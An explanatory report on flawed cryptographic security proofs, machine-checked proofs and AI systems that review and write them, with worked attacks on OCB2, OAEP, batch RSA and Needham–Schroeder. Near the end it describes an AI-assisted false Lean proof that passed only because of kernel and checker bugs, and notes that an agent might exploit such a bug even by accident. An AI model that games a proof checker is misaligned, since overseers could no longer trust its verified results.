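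A stronger assumption can also close the gap, as in the TLS handshake. In 2012, Saqib Kakvi and Eike Kiltz gave Full Domain Hash itself a tight proof by assuming that nobody can tell whether a small exponent e divides a secret number derived from N. The designer then has to decide whether the new assumption is more believable than the claim that the old loss is harmless.

Many standards bodies accept the gap. The Internet Engineering Task Force made a partial exception for Schnorr signatures. It required signers to hash the public key along with the message, so that security for many users would follow tightly from security for one. But the proof for one user was already very loose, so this removed only a small part of the loss.

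MQDSS, a signature scheme submitted to the US competition for quantum-resistant standards, fell short of its intended security. Its designers had an asymptotic reduction from the problem of solving systems of quadratic equations, and they chose parameters for 128-bit security based on the best attacks on that problem. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge signatures in about 2^95 operations without solving the equations any faster. The attack takes exponential time, so the asymptotic theorem still holds.

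## Checking whether the written proof is correct

Designers can describe the right protocol, choose a good definition and a credible assumption, and still make a mistake in the proof. A reviewer looking for one concentrates on the reduction. Four questions cover most of the work:

- Does the attacker see the same things inside the reduction as in the real game? In the opening example, encryption with a pseudorandom function, the distinguisher D computes each ciphertext just as the sender would. If a reduction produces values with a different distribution, an attacker who breaks the real scheme may fail inside the reduction.
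- Can the reduction answer every request? D has an oracle for the function, so it can encrypt anything. A reduction without the private key needs some other way to decrypt or sign.
- Does the bound include every unlucky event? In the example, the random string r can repeat, which adds a second term to the bound.
- Does each component meet the definition that the proof relies on, in the way the scheme actually uses it?

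A small oversight can invalidate a security proof. Koblitz and Menezes describe a method for checking RSA signatures in batches. With the public exponent 3, a verifier checks a single signature s on a message M by comparing s³ with the hash h(M), modulo N. To save time on a batch, the verifier multiplies all the signatures, cubes the product and compares it with the product of the hashes. The security proof assumed that all the messages in a batch were different, but the definition did not require this. An attacker who has a genuine signature s on M can therefore get a batch accepted that includes a message M′ the signer never signed. The attacker submits M with the signature h(M′)·s, and three copies of M′ with the signature 1. Cubing the product of the signatures gives h(M′)³·h(M), which equals the product of the hashes.

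### OCB2

OCB2 is an authenticated encryption method that takes hardly more computation than encryption alone. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and the international standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu reread the proof to learn from it and look for improvements. They noticed a small gap and tried to repair it, because they believed the design was secure. After several failed attempts, they found an attack instead, which they published in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018).

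The sender first encrypts a nonce N with the block cipher E to get a secret block L. A fixed operation called doubling turns L into further blocks, written 2L, 4L and so on. These serve as masks, which the sender XORs into the data so that equal message blocks encrypt differently at different positions. Let ℓ be the block that encodes the number 128, the length of a full block in bits. For a message of two full blocks, M1 and M2, the ciphertext is

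C1 = 2L XOR E(2L XOR M1)
C2 = M2 XOR E(4L XOR ℓ).

The first line masks both the input and the output of the block cipher, while the second masks only the input. OCB2 always treats the last block in the second way. In a one-block message the only block is also the last, so the ciphertext is M1 XOR E(2L XOR ℓ), and the tag is E(2L XOR 4L XOR M1). The forgery uses a two-block message to produce a valid one-block ciphertext:

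1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message with M1 = ℓ and a known M2. Computing M2 XOR C2 gives the attacker the value E(4L XOR ℓ).
2. The attacker sends the receiver the one-block ciphertext C1 XOR ℓ with the same nonce, and uses E(4L XOR ℓ) as the tag.
3. The receiver XORs the ciphertext with E(2L XOR ℓ). Since C1 is 2L XOR E(2L XOR ℓ), this leaves the plaintext 2L XOR ℓ.
4. The receiver computes the expected tag, E(2L XOR 4L XOR 2L XOR ℓ). The two copies of 2L cancel, which leaves E(4L XOR ℓ). This matches the attacker's tag, so the receiver accepts the message.

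The forgery always succeeds, whatever the block cipher or key length, and takes only a few XORs. The block ℓ consists of 120 zero bits, then a one, then seven more zeros, a pattern that could occur in ordinary padded data.

The proof failed on the last of the reviewer's four questions. It replaced the masked block cipher with an ideal component that behaves like a separate random permutation for each mask. In *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, Minematsu (2018) explains that Rogaway had justified this replacement only for attackers who never invert the version that masks only the input, and never use the same mask in both that version and the one that also masks the output. The second restriction matters because the two versions turn the same input X into E(2L XOR X) and 2L XOR E(2L XOR X), so XORing the results reveals the mask 2L.

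The sender never breaks the rule, because each message has a new nonce and so new masks. But a forger can reuse a nonce when sending a ciphertext to the receiver. In the attack, the sender uses the mask 2L on both sides of the block cipher, and the receiver then uses it on the input only. A reduction that runs this attacker has to make the forbidden query, so the result about the component no longer applies. Rogaway's paper covered this step with a brief remark about intuition. Its definition of forgery also left the check of whether the attacker had won outside the game, so the proof did not account for the queries needed to check the forged message.

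The forged message decrypts to 2L XOR ℓ, so an attacker who sees the decryption learns L. With L, they can obtain the block cipher's output on any input and forge any message. Inoue and Minematsu first reported that the secrecy of messages was unaffected, but two weeks later Bertram Poettering showed that it was affected. Three days after that, Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, showed how to decrypt complete messages. These attacks on secrecy need a receiver that processes altered ciphertexts, so they do not help someone who can only eavesdrop. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". The four researchers combined their results in a joint paper, and according to Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), ISO removed OCB2 from its standards that year.

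Other cryptographers had studied OCB2 before the forgery was found, showing that its security bound was tight and examining what happened when users repeated nonces. In 2013 two of them published a new security analysis that they said covered OCB2, and the forgery refuted that part of the analysis too.

The earlier version OCB1 and the later OCB3 are not affected because they never use the same mask in both ways. Repairing OCB2 takes only one more XOR, to mask the output for the last block as well. Inoue and colleagues proved the repaired version secure with essentially the bound Rogaway had claimed, but it is incompatible with unmodified OCB2 software. Patents had kept OCB2 out of most open-source libraries, so any affected products were probably commercial and hard to identify.

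### OAEP

An earlier gap, in the proof of a public-key encryption method called OAEP, turned out much better for users. Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP in 1994, and its RSA version became the industry standard for RSA encryption. To encrypt a message x, the sender appends a fixed number of zeros, picks a random string r and uses two hash functions, G and H, to compute

s = (x followed by zeros) XOR G(r)
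t = r XOR H(s).

The ciphertext is f(s, t), where f is a function such as RSA that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without the private key. The receiver reverses f, recovers r and then x, and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

The proof treats G and H as random oracles. The reduction has no private key, so it answers decryption requests by looking through the values that the attacker has hashed. If some r and s among them produce the submitted ciphertext, the reduction can work out the message. Otherwise it rejects the ciphertext, on the reasoning that an attacker who has not asked for G(r) has almost no chance of getting the zeros right.

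Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* describes an exception. The attacker is trying to learn something about a target ciphertext, and the encryption oracle, not the attacker, hashed the r used in it. Suppose the attacker can alter the target ciphertext so that some bits in the message part of s flip, t changes to compensate, and r stays the same. The result is a valid encryption of the target message with those bits flipped. A real receiver would decrypt it, and the attacker could flip the bits back to read the target message. The reduction wrongly rejects the altered ciphertext because it has no record of a request for G(r).

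Confusion over a definition helped hide the gap. The 1994 paper correctly proved that OAEP had a property called plaintext awareness, then claimed without proof that this implied security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The property implies that security only if the attacker loses access to the decryption oracle before seeing the target ciphertext. In 1998 another paper gave the same name to a stronger property, proved that this one was sufficient, and called OAEP plaintext-aware without proving that it had the stronger property. A reader could easily have mistaken the two papers together for a complete proof.

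Shoup showed that no standard proof that treats f as a black box could close the gap. However, RSA has extra algebraic structure, which Shoup used to sketch a proof for RSA with exponent 3. *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2000) then covered all exponents. Its proof assumes that an attacker cannot recover even s from the ciphertext. In general, this is a stronger assumption than that the attacker cannot recover s and t together, but for RSA the two are equivalent. Shoup described RSA-OAEP as secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". The proof for all exponents has a much looser bound, but it justified continued use of the standard.

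### What a flaw can mean

When someone finds an error in a proof, according to Koblitz and Menezes, it can mean one of four things:

1. Someone can repair the proof or find another proof of the same result, perhaps after a small change to the protocol.
2. Only a weaker result is provable, with a stronger assumption or a looser bound.
3. No satisfactory proof exists, but a convincing informal argument rules out the same attacks.
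4. A realistic attack shows that the theorem is false.

RSA-OAEP belongs to the second group and OCB2 to the fourth. Nobody could have determined this from the gaps in their proofs alone, since the researchers who found the gap in OCB2's proof also began by trying to repair it. This supports Koblitz and Menezes's advice to assume the worst until someone shows otherwise.

They list ten major flawed proofs, all for protocols of practical importance. Besides OAEP, the list includes these:

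| Scheme | Proof published | Flaw reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCM authenticated encryption | 2004 | 2012 | Repaired with a weaker bound |
| HMQV key exchange | 2005 | 2007 | Some versions open to attack |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC authentication codes | 2005 and 2006 | 2016 | Weaker bound for CBC-MAC, claim restored for EMAC |
| XLS, a way to extend a cipher to longer inputs | 2007 | 2014 | Completely insecure, withdrawn |
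| Ideal cipher built from a random oracle | 2008 | 2011 | New proof for 14 rounds instead of 6, with a loose bound |

Seven of the ten proofs appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. Koblitz and Menezes blame the way academics publish. Researchers need to publish many papers, and conference deadlines rush both authors and reviewers. Authors usually put their proofs in an appendix, which reviewers are not expected to read, and careful reviewing earns little recognition. Bellare and Rogaway themselves warned that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable". The volume of work has also grown, from fewer than four papers a week on cryptography's main preprint server in 2002 to about 24 a week in 2018.

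According to *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026), however, the field has matured enough that cryptographers routinely find and correct such errors. The corrections in the table still took from two years to more than a decade, and the OCB2 error lasted 14 years. The table doesn't show how common such errors are, because nobody has counted the correct proofs. A proof's age is weak evidence that it is correct unless someone independent has worked through it line by line.

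### The quarrel over the word "proof"

Koblitz and Menezes prefer to call a security proof an "argument". To most people, they say, a mathematical proof suggests complete certainty. It also suggests something so technical that only specialists could question it, which may discourage the scrutiny that a protocol needs. They also accuse their colleagues of inconsistently treating proofs as essential but errors in proofs as unimportant.

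Theorists have objected strongly to Koblitz and Menezes's papers. Oded Goldreich, who credits rigorous proofs with turning cryptography from an art into a science, answered the first with a 2006 essay that accused the pair of misunderstanding theoretical research. Jonathan Katz said that rejecting cryptographic proofs for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". Ivan Damgård argued in 2007 that theorists and practitioners both often misunderstand what such proofs mean in practice and should think about it more carefully.

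The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes quote Katz's remark with approval, and they accept that proofs impose discipline on designers and rule out certain kinds of attack. They also note that an obstacle in a proof can point to a weakness in the protocol, as the gap in OCB2's proof did. A new word would not have exposed that gap, but it might have made readers less willing to accept the missing step without checking it.

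### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can now do some of the reading that human reviewers skip, and in at least one case they have found a fatal error. The case involved succinct non-interactive arguments, which are very short proofs that a computation was done correctly. In a preprint, Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed to build them for a very broad class of statements from the hardness of Learning With Errors alone, without random oracles, a result cryptographers had wanted for decades.

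Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, describe how a Google model reviewed the preprint. Its instructions were to write a review, check its own criticisms for mistakes and invented claims, revise the review, and repeat the check before producing a final version. The model found a mismatch between a definition and the construction meant to satisfy it. The construction uses random bits to compress a long proof into a short digest called a shadow. The definition required two valid proofs that agree on the part being examined to produce the same shadow for every choice of the random bits, but the construction guaranteed this only for nearly every choice. Because the security argument relied on the stronger requirement, a cheating prover could look for one of the rare bad choices and use it to prove a false statement.

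Two outside experts confirmed that the flaw was fatal, but noted that the model had also raised less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev added a red warning to the preprint and helped write the published account. The case shows that a model can find a deep error, but we can't tell from one success how many errors such reviews miss.

Building a reliable automatic reviewer is harder than building a program that finds software bugs, because a crash confirms a software bug, but only expert judgment can confirm most gaps in a proof. In *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to turn that judgment into explicit rules for a system called A0. One document guides the search for flaws, another lists the known flaws in each test case, and a third sets the credit for each finding. When the rules do not cover a finding, experts judge it and revise the documents.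 Without the experts, a system scored against a list of known flaws might get no credit for discovering a new one.

*Agent-Based Auditing of Mathematical Proofs in Research Papers* describes another system, which first maps how a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems depend on one another. It then checks individual steps, looks for inconsistencies across the paper and searches for counterexamples. Such a map could help find errors like the one in OAEP, where each proof was valid but the results together did not establish the claimed security.

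AI agents can avoid part of the problem of judgment by looking for attacks, which other people can run. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports that eight published constructions fail at their stated parameters or claims. In one, a commitment can be opened to any message, though it is meant to fix a hidden message until the sender reveals it. In several cases, a simulation or parameter calculation used a different probability distribution from the one claimed, which is the kind of error a reviewer's first question is meant to catch. All the failures were in the constructions, not in the hardness assumptions they were built on. The search found no break in three other schemes, but their guarantees were narrower than a casual reader would think.

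A review that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives examples from pure mathematics. A system called OSVerify found substantial mistakes in all eleven preprints in a set that had passed OpenAI's internal review, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof in which OSVerify had found a major error. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke it.

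## Having a computer check the cryptographic argument

The errors in the OAEP and OCB2 proofs survived for years because readers accepted steps that nobody had written out. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so an author cannot leave a step to intuition. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) quotes Shai Halevi's 2005 remark that cryptographers "generate more proofs than we carefully verify". Barthe recounts that Halevi also suggested that machines could help with such proofs.

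### A reduction as a series of programs

To make a reduction checkable, the author first writes the security game as a program. It picks the key and the secret bit, runs the attacker and answers its requests. The attacker is an unknown procedure that can call the oracles and do nothing else to the game. The author then changes the program in small steps and bounds how much each change can affect the attacker's chance of winning. A tutorial for TeXFrog, a tool for writing such proofs, does this for the encryption scheme from the start of the report. The games are roughly these:

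- Game 0 is the real game, with F_k(r) as the pad.
- Game 1 takes the pad from a random function R. The distinguisher D from the earlier proof, now written as a program, connects it to Game 0.
- Game 2 picks a new random pad for every message, even if r repeats. It matches Game 1 until the first repeat.
- Game 3 ignores the message and returns a random string.

EasyCrypt, a proof assistant built for this kind of argument, uses rules that relate two programs to justify the steps. A relational statement means that if its precondition holds when the two programs start, their random choices can be paired so that its postcondition holds when they finish.

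The step from Game 2 to Game 3 shows how this works. In slightly simplified EasyCrypt notation, the two encryption procedures are:

```
Game 2                   Game 3
r <$ dtext;              r <$ dtext;
y <$ dtext;              c <$ dtext;
return (r, y +^ m);      return (r, c);
```

Here `<$ dtext` picks a random 128-bit string, `+^` is XOR, and m is whichever of the two messages the secret bit selects. The author states:

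```
equiv [Game2.enc ~ Game3.enc : ={m} ==> ={res}]
```

This means that if both procedures get the same m, they return the same result. Two programs that choose at random usually won't agree, so whoever writes the proof has to say how to pair their choices. The command `rnd (fun y => y +^ m{1})` pairs each pad y in Game 2 with the string c = y XOR m in Game 3. With four-bit strings, if m is 0101, the pad 0011 is paired with the string 0110, and both games return 0110. EasyCrypt then requires a proof that the pairing is one-to-one and that paired values are equally likely. Both are true, because XORing with m again restores y and all strings have the same probability. Stoughton (2024) teaches the rule on single bits, and *The Real/Ideal Paradigm* (Stoughton, 2024) then covers this encryption scheme.

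The attacker makes many requests, so the author also supplies an invariant, a relation between the two games' variables that holds before and after every request. The step from Game 1 to Game 2 can use a standard rule. If two games agree unless some bad event happens, the attacker's chance of winning changes by at most the probability of that event. Applying this rule directly doubles the term q(q−1)/2^129 in the earlier bound. The hand calculation took into account that the attacker would have won half of the affected runs anyway, and a machine-checked proof needs an extra argument to recover the factor of two.

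### Searching for the steps

CryptoVerif, developed by Bruno Blanchet, searches for the series of games itself. The user describes the protocol, the assumptions and the goal, and CryptoVerif uses each assumption as a replacement rule. In the example, the rule would be that a program that uses k only to compute F_k may use a random function instead, which changes the attacker's advantage by at most Adv_prf. If no rule fits, CryptoVerif rearranges the program, for instance by renaming variables or removing unused code, and tries again. It succeeds when it reaches a game in which the goal plainly holds, and then adds up the changes to bound the attacker's advantage. A failed search doesn't show that the scheme is insecure.

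Ma and colleagues point out that CryptoVerif has a fixed set of transformations. It needs extensive guidance for, or cannot handle, an argument that requires a new kind of reduction or facts about the mathematics inside a scheme. Proof assistants can express such arguments, but the user has to write them.

| Tool | What the user provides | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoVerif | Protocol, assumptions, goal and sometimes hints | A series of games and a bound, if the search succeeds |
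| EasyCrypt | Games, reductions, invariants and proof steps, with automatic solvers for routine logic | A checked theorem with an explicit bound |
| CertiCrypt | Much the same, within the general-purpose proof assistant Rocq | A checked theorem based on a formal definition of what the programs do |
| CryptHOL | Protocols modelled as interacting systems, with proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle | A checked theorem, with support for combining protocols |
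| VCVio | Games and proofs in the proof assistant Lean | A checked theorem, though the library's core definitions still change often |

ProVerif and Tamarin are more automatic than any of these, but they treat encryption as perfect and so cannot give probabilities.

### ML-KEM

ML-KEM, the US standard for quantum-resistant key exchange, lets someone send a fresh secret key to anyone with a public key. In 2024 José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues published an EasyCrypt proof that it withstands chosen-ciphertext attacks. According to Ma and colleagues, the work took more than ten experts one or two years.

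The proof has two main parts. The first shows that a simple encryption scheme inside ML-KEM withstands chosen-plaintext attacks if a structured variant of Learning With Errors is hard. The second deals with the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, which adds protection against altered ciphertexts:

1. The sender picks a random message and hashes it together with a hash of the public key. The result supplies both the shared key and the random values for encrypting the message.
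2. The receiver decrypts the message, repeats the hash and encrypts the message again.
3. If the new ciphertext differs from the one received, the receiver outputs an unrelated random-looking key.

As in OAEP, the reduction has no private key and answers decryption requests by searching the attacker's earlier hash requests. This is safe because the receiver encrypts the decrypted message again as a check, so an attacker can hardly produce an acceptable ciphertext without first hashing the message. But ML-KEM very occasionally decrypts a correctly made ciphertext to the wrong message, so the bound needs a term for such failures, and the EasyCrypt proof covers them.

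The theorem uses the random oracle model with ordinary queries only, which is a real limitation for a scheme meant to resist quantum computers.

### The gap in Dilithium's proof

Dilithium is the signature scheme behind the US standard ML-DSA. To sign a message m, the signer picks secret random values and computes a value w from them. The signer then hashes w and m to get a challenge c, and computes a response z from c, the random values and the private key. Some responses would leak information about the key, so the signer discards those and starts again with a new w.

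The reduction has to produce signatures without the private key, so it chooses w, c and z together and then programs the random oracle to return c for w and m. As an intermediate step, a 2018 proof by Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Schaffner replaced the real signer with one that picks c at random and programs the oracle only when it accepts the response. The proof treated the two signers as interchangeable unless the attacker had already asked for the hash of w and m.

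*Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium* describes a gap in that proof, which Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues found while trying to formalize a variant of it in EasyCrypt. The proof replaces the real signer with one that forgets its failed attempts and writes only successful challenges into the random oracle, which biases the oracle toward success.

To see the bias in a toy case, suppose there are only two possible values of w, and half of all challenges succeed for each. With the real signer, both values hash to successful challenges in one third of the cases in which signing is possible at all. With the replacement signer, the chosen value always succeeds and the other succeeds half the time, so both succeed in half of the cases. The bias is tiny in Dilithium because w has so many possible values, but the 2018 bound had no term for it.

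Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Schaffner confirmed the gap, which seems to have no simple fix. Lyubashevsky's 2012 proof contains the same oversight, but its bound was loose enough to remain correct. A second team found the gap independently, in a paper without a machine-checked proof, so careful readers could have caught it by hand. But nobody reported it while Dilithium went through the US competition.

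The repaired proof adds another game:

1. The signer picks random challenges and programs the oracle for every attempt, including the failures. The programmed values are then unbiased, and the attacker notices only if it has already asked for one of those hashes.
2. The signer stops programming the oracle for failed attempts. The attacker notices only if it asks for a hash involving a discarded w, which it has never seen.
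3. A simulator without the private key produces the successful attempts.

Signing has no fixed limit on the number of attempts, so checking some of these changes one attempt at a time takes infinitely many games. Barbosa and colleagues had to prove that the total effect stays finite and small. The EasyCrypt proof is about 6,000 lines long, not counting several thousand lines added to general libraries.

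The new bound is weaker than the one Dilithium's designers had claimed, which added at most 2^-254 to an attacker's chance of success. At the lowest security level considered, with 2^64 signatures and 2^128 hash computations, the corrected figure is 2^-206 for a classical attacker and 2^-58 for a quantum one. Barbosa and colleagues consider this comfortably sufficient, so Dilithium kept its parameters. EasyCrypt has checked only the classical proof, and the figures use a heuristic estimate of how often signing attempts fail. In a public notice, Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues urged cryptographers who had used the same signing technique to recheck their own proofs.

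### Koblitz's objections

At the Crypto conference in 2006, Blanchet and David Pointcheval presented an automated proof for Full Domain Hash, the RSA-type signature scheme discussed earlier. It appeared to reproduce Bellare and Rogaway's reduction. As Koblitz and Menezes recount, Koblitz compared the two and found the computer's version much less satisfactory:

- It contained no reduction that simulated the forger's requests, only an intuitive argument in formal dress.
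- The loss factor, the number of hash requests, came from allowing for some values being easier to invert than others, and not from the interaction with the forger.
- It was unclear whether the program could produce Coron's better bound.
- The probabilities were inappropriate if a noticeable fraction of keys were weak.
- The prover itself ran to 14,800 lines of code.

Later work addresses much of this criticism. In 2009 Santiago Zanella Béguelin and colleagues used CertiCrypt to check both Bellare and Rogaway's argument and Coron's improvement. The Dilithium proof also contains explicit reductions that answer the attacker's requests. The complaint about code size applies to every checker, since a bug in the checker can invalidate the result.

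Koblitz and Menezes wrote in 2019 that it was not yet clear whether such tools would make proofs more reliable with less human effort, or whether cryptographers would widely adopt them. The Dilithium case is good evidence that the tools make proofs more reliable, but the ML-KEM proof took far more effort than a paper proof would have.

### AI agents that write the proofs

ShannonProver, presented by Ma and colleagues in July 2026, uses AI agents to write most of a computer-checked proof. An expert writes the scheme, the security definition and the final theorem in EasyCrypt. One agent plans the intermediate games and lemmas, and others prove the lemmas. Ordinary software shows the agents which known facts apply at each point and, when an agent gets stuck, starts a new one on another branch.

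Ma and colleagues tested the proving component on 40 lemmas from a collection of more than 1,600. Agents had little trouble with lemmas that mostly required stepping through a procedure. A single agent succeeded in 67% of runs on lemmas that needed an invariant or a change of game, and starting more agents raised the success rate to 90%.

The larger tests gave mixed results:

- For ChaCha20-Poly1305, an authenticated encryption method used in TLS, ShannonProver built a complete proof from the definitions and the final theorem in 5 hours for about $420. The original work probably took experts several months. The planning agent had to rework about a fifth of its lemmas.
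- For MEE-CBC, the tag, pad and encrypt method of older TLS versions, it proved three main theorems with 33 supporting lemmas. Each theorem took between 23 and 41 minutes. It reused an existing checked proof for CBC mode.
- For CMAC, a message authentication code, the agents received the experts' lemmas. They proved 299 of 333 statements, and five more kept their existing proofs. The 29 unfinished statements include the main security theorem.

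For the first two successes, the models may have seen the original proofs in training, because those proofs are public and come with EasyCrypt. The CMAC scripts are private, but the tasks differ too much to tell how much any exposure helped. The specialized software, ShannonProver, also deserves only part of the credit, because Claude Opus 5, the model that did the planning, completed the ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof without it in 8 hours.

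Experts still have to write the definitions and decide whether the final theorem is worth proving. They often discover which abstractions a proof needs only while writing it, and ShannonProver doesn't yet help them revise the original definitions. The human experts on the CMAC project could not formalize one part of the paper argument as written, and they ended up with a looser bound. An agent told to leave the theorem unchanged cannot decide to accept a looser bound.

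### What a checked proof still trusts

A computer can check that a theorem follows from the definitions the user wrote down, but a human still has to check that those definitions match the protocol and the attacker. The TLS 1.3 proof in CryptoVerif does not consider attacks that trick the two sides into using weaker options, and an automated analysis with another tool missed the Selfie attack because of a gap in its model.

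Barbosa and colleagues did not have EasyCrypt check how long the reductions in their Dilithium proof run. A theorem stating only that some solver for the hard problem exists would be nearly worthless, because a solver with unlimited time always exists. Their theorem therefore names the particular reductions, and a reader has to inspect them to confirm that they take about as long as the attacker.

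Axioms need the same attention. They include the hardness assumptions and can include lemmas not yet proved. EasyCrypt accepts the command `admit` as a placeholder for a missing proof, so an assessor should search the whole development for it, including imported files. The agents' CMAC proofs, for example, depend on some unproved statements. For complete proofs, ShannonProver forbids changing the theorem or adding assumptions, and rejects any file that contains `admit`.

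The checker can also be wrong. Barthe explains that EasyCrypt has built-in rules for relating programs but no formal definition of what programs do, so nobody can prove those rules correct inside EasyCrypt. This makes it easier to experiment with new rules, but users have to take more on trust than with CertiCrypt. Ma and colleagues argue that an agent's mistakes cannot lead to a false theorem because EasyCrypt rejects every invalid proof. That is true only if EasyCrypt has no bug that an agent might exploit, even by accident.

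Lean had such a bug. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the fault to Lean's kernel, which makes the final check on every proof.

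Lean's kernel mishandled certain data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. If a parameter did not appear in any of the data fields, the helper type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could then lead to a contradiction. Lean's normal input system would have caught the expression, but a user can send definitions directly to the kernel. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

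The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. This version checked the vanished parameter but had a different bug. When an expression extracted a field from a data structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The false proof contained an expression that exploited this bug, in the place that Lean failed to inspect. nanoda's developer had fixed the bug a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

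de Moura still recommends independent checkers, because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs and would have failed against an up-to-date nanoda. An AI system from OpenAI later found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped with the July proof, because its author had copied the faulty part of the design from Lean.

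## Choosing between symbolic and computational analysis

EasyCrypt and CryptoVerif check proofs in the computational model, where messages are bit strings and the attacker can be any algorithm within stated resources. ProVerif and Tamarin work in the symbolic model, where messages are formal terms and the attacker can apply only listed rules to them. As Delaune (2025) puts it, a symbolic model lists what the attacker can do, while a computational model lists only what it can't do. Reasoning about rules is easier to automate than reasoning about probabilities, so symbolic tools can handle larger protocols. But they can't find attacks that use actions not on the list.

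### The Dolev–Yao attacker

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described the usual symbolic attacker in the early 1980s. It controls the network, so it can read, block, redirect and replay every message. It can also take part as an ordinary user with keys of its own. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, gives rules for what such an attacker can work out:

- It knows every message it has seen.
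- If it knows two messages, it can join them into a pair.
- If it knows a pair, it can split it into its two parts.
- If it knows a message and a key, it can encrypt the message with the key.
- If it knows a ciphertext and the matching decryption key, it can recover the message.

The only other thing the attacker can do to a ciphertext is pass it on. It can't flip a bit, for example, although that is how an attacker tampers with the encryption scheme at the start of this report. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends the assumption of perfect encryption on the grounds that the analysis is meant to find attacks that bypass encryption.

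### Needham–Schroeder and Lowe's attack

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity with public-key encryption. The full version has seven messages, four of which fetch public keys from a server. If Alice and Bob already have each other's keys, they need only the other three. Below, {…}_Bob means a ciphertext that only Bob can decrypt, and N_A and N_B are nonces, here random values that Alice and Bob choose for this run.

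1. Alice sends Bob {N_A, Alice}_Bob.
2. Bob sends Alice {N_A, N_B}_Alice.
3. Alice sends Bob {N_B}_Bob.

Only Bob can extract N_A from Alice's message, so Alice concludes that the reply comes from Bob. Only Alice can extract N_B from that reply, so Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analyzed the protocol in a logic of authentication, and the logic approved it. The attack that Lowe found 17 years after the protocol's publication uses Mallory, a legitimate user who cheats. The logic had not allowed for such a user. The attack begins when Alice contacts Mallory for some ordinary purpose:

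1. Alice sends Mallory {N_A, Alice}_Mallory.
2. Mallory decrypts this, encrypts the contents for Bob and sends him {N_A, Alice}_Bob.
3. Bob thinks that Alice has contacted him and replies with {N_A, N_B}_Alice. Mallory can't read this reply, but forwards it to Alice.
4. Alice finds her own N_A in it, as she expects from Mallory, and answers with {N_B}_Mallory.
5. Mallory decrypts N_B and sends Bob {N_B}_Bob.

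Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, who never tried to reach him. Mallory has used only the listed rules, so stronger encryption would not help. The fix is to add Bob's name to his reply, making it {N_A, N_B, Bob}_Alice. When Mallory forwards this, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Mallory's and stops.

Lowe found the attack with FDR, a program that tries every possible sequence of events in a small system. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a system with one Alice and one Bob who each complete a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. The proof depends on the rules, and Lowe notes that they can fail with CBC encryption, because an attacker can sometimes cut the ciphertext of a pair into valid ciphertexts of its parts.

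### Searching an unlimited number of sessions

Lowe's attack needs two sessions running at the same time, and other attacks may need more. ProVerif and Tamarin can prove a protocol secure for any number of sessions without a separate manual proof.

Bruno Blanchet's ProVerif translates the protocol and the attacker's rules into implications. Bob's part in Needham–Schroeder becomes roughly "if the attacker knows {x, Alice}_Bob, it can learn {x, N_B}_Alice". ProVerif combines these implications until no new ones appear. If none of them lets the attacker learn the secret, no attack within the rules exists. Each implication can apply any number of times, so the result covers unlimited sessions. However, the implications do not record how many times a step can happen, so ProVerif may report a false attack that repeats a step the real protocol performs only once.

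Tamarin usually works backwards from a successful attack, searching for earlier steps that could have led to it. Each possibility becomes a separate case with its own steps to explain, such as how the attacker got a certain key. A case closes when it leads to a contradiction, such as someone using a nonce before it existed. If every case closes, the protocol is secure within the model. If Tamarin can explain every step in some case, that case describes an attack. Tamarin tracks state more precisely than ProVerif, which helps with protocols that update their keys repeatedly. Linker, Sasse and Basin used it to verify PQ3, the iMessage protocol in which devices keep replacing their keys throughout a conversation.

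Neither ProVerif nor Tamarin is guaranteed to finish. No algorithm can decide for every protocol whether a secret stays safe over unlimited sessions. ProVerif can keep deriving longer terms, such as a message encrypted once, then twice, and so on. Tamarin can keep tracing a key back through earlier rounds of a loop without end. The user can often help by simplifying the model or by supplying an intermediate claim for the tool to prove first.

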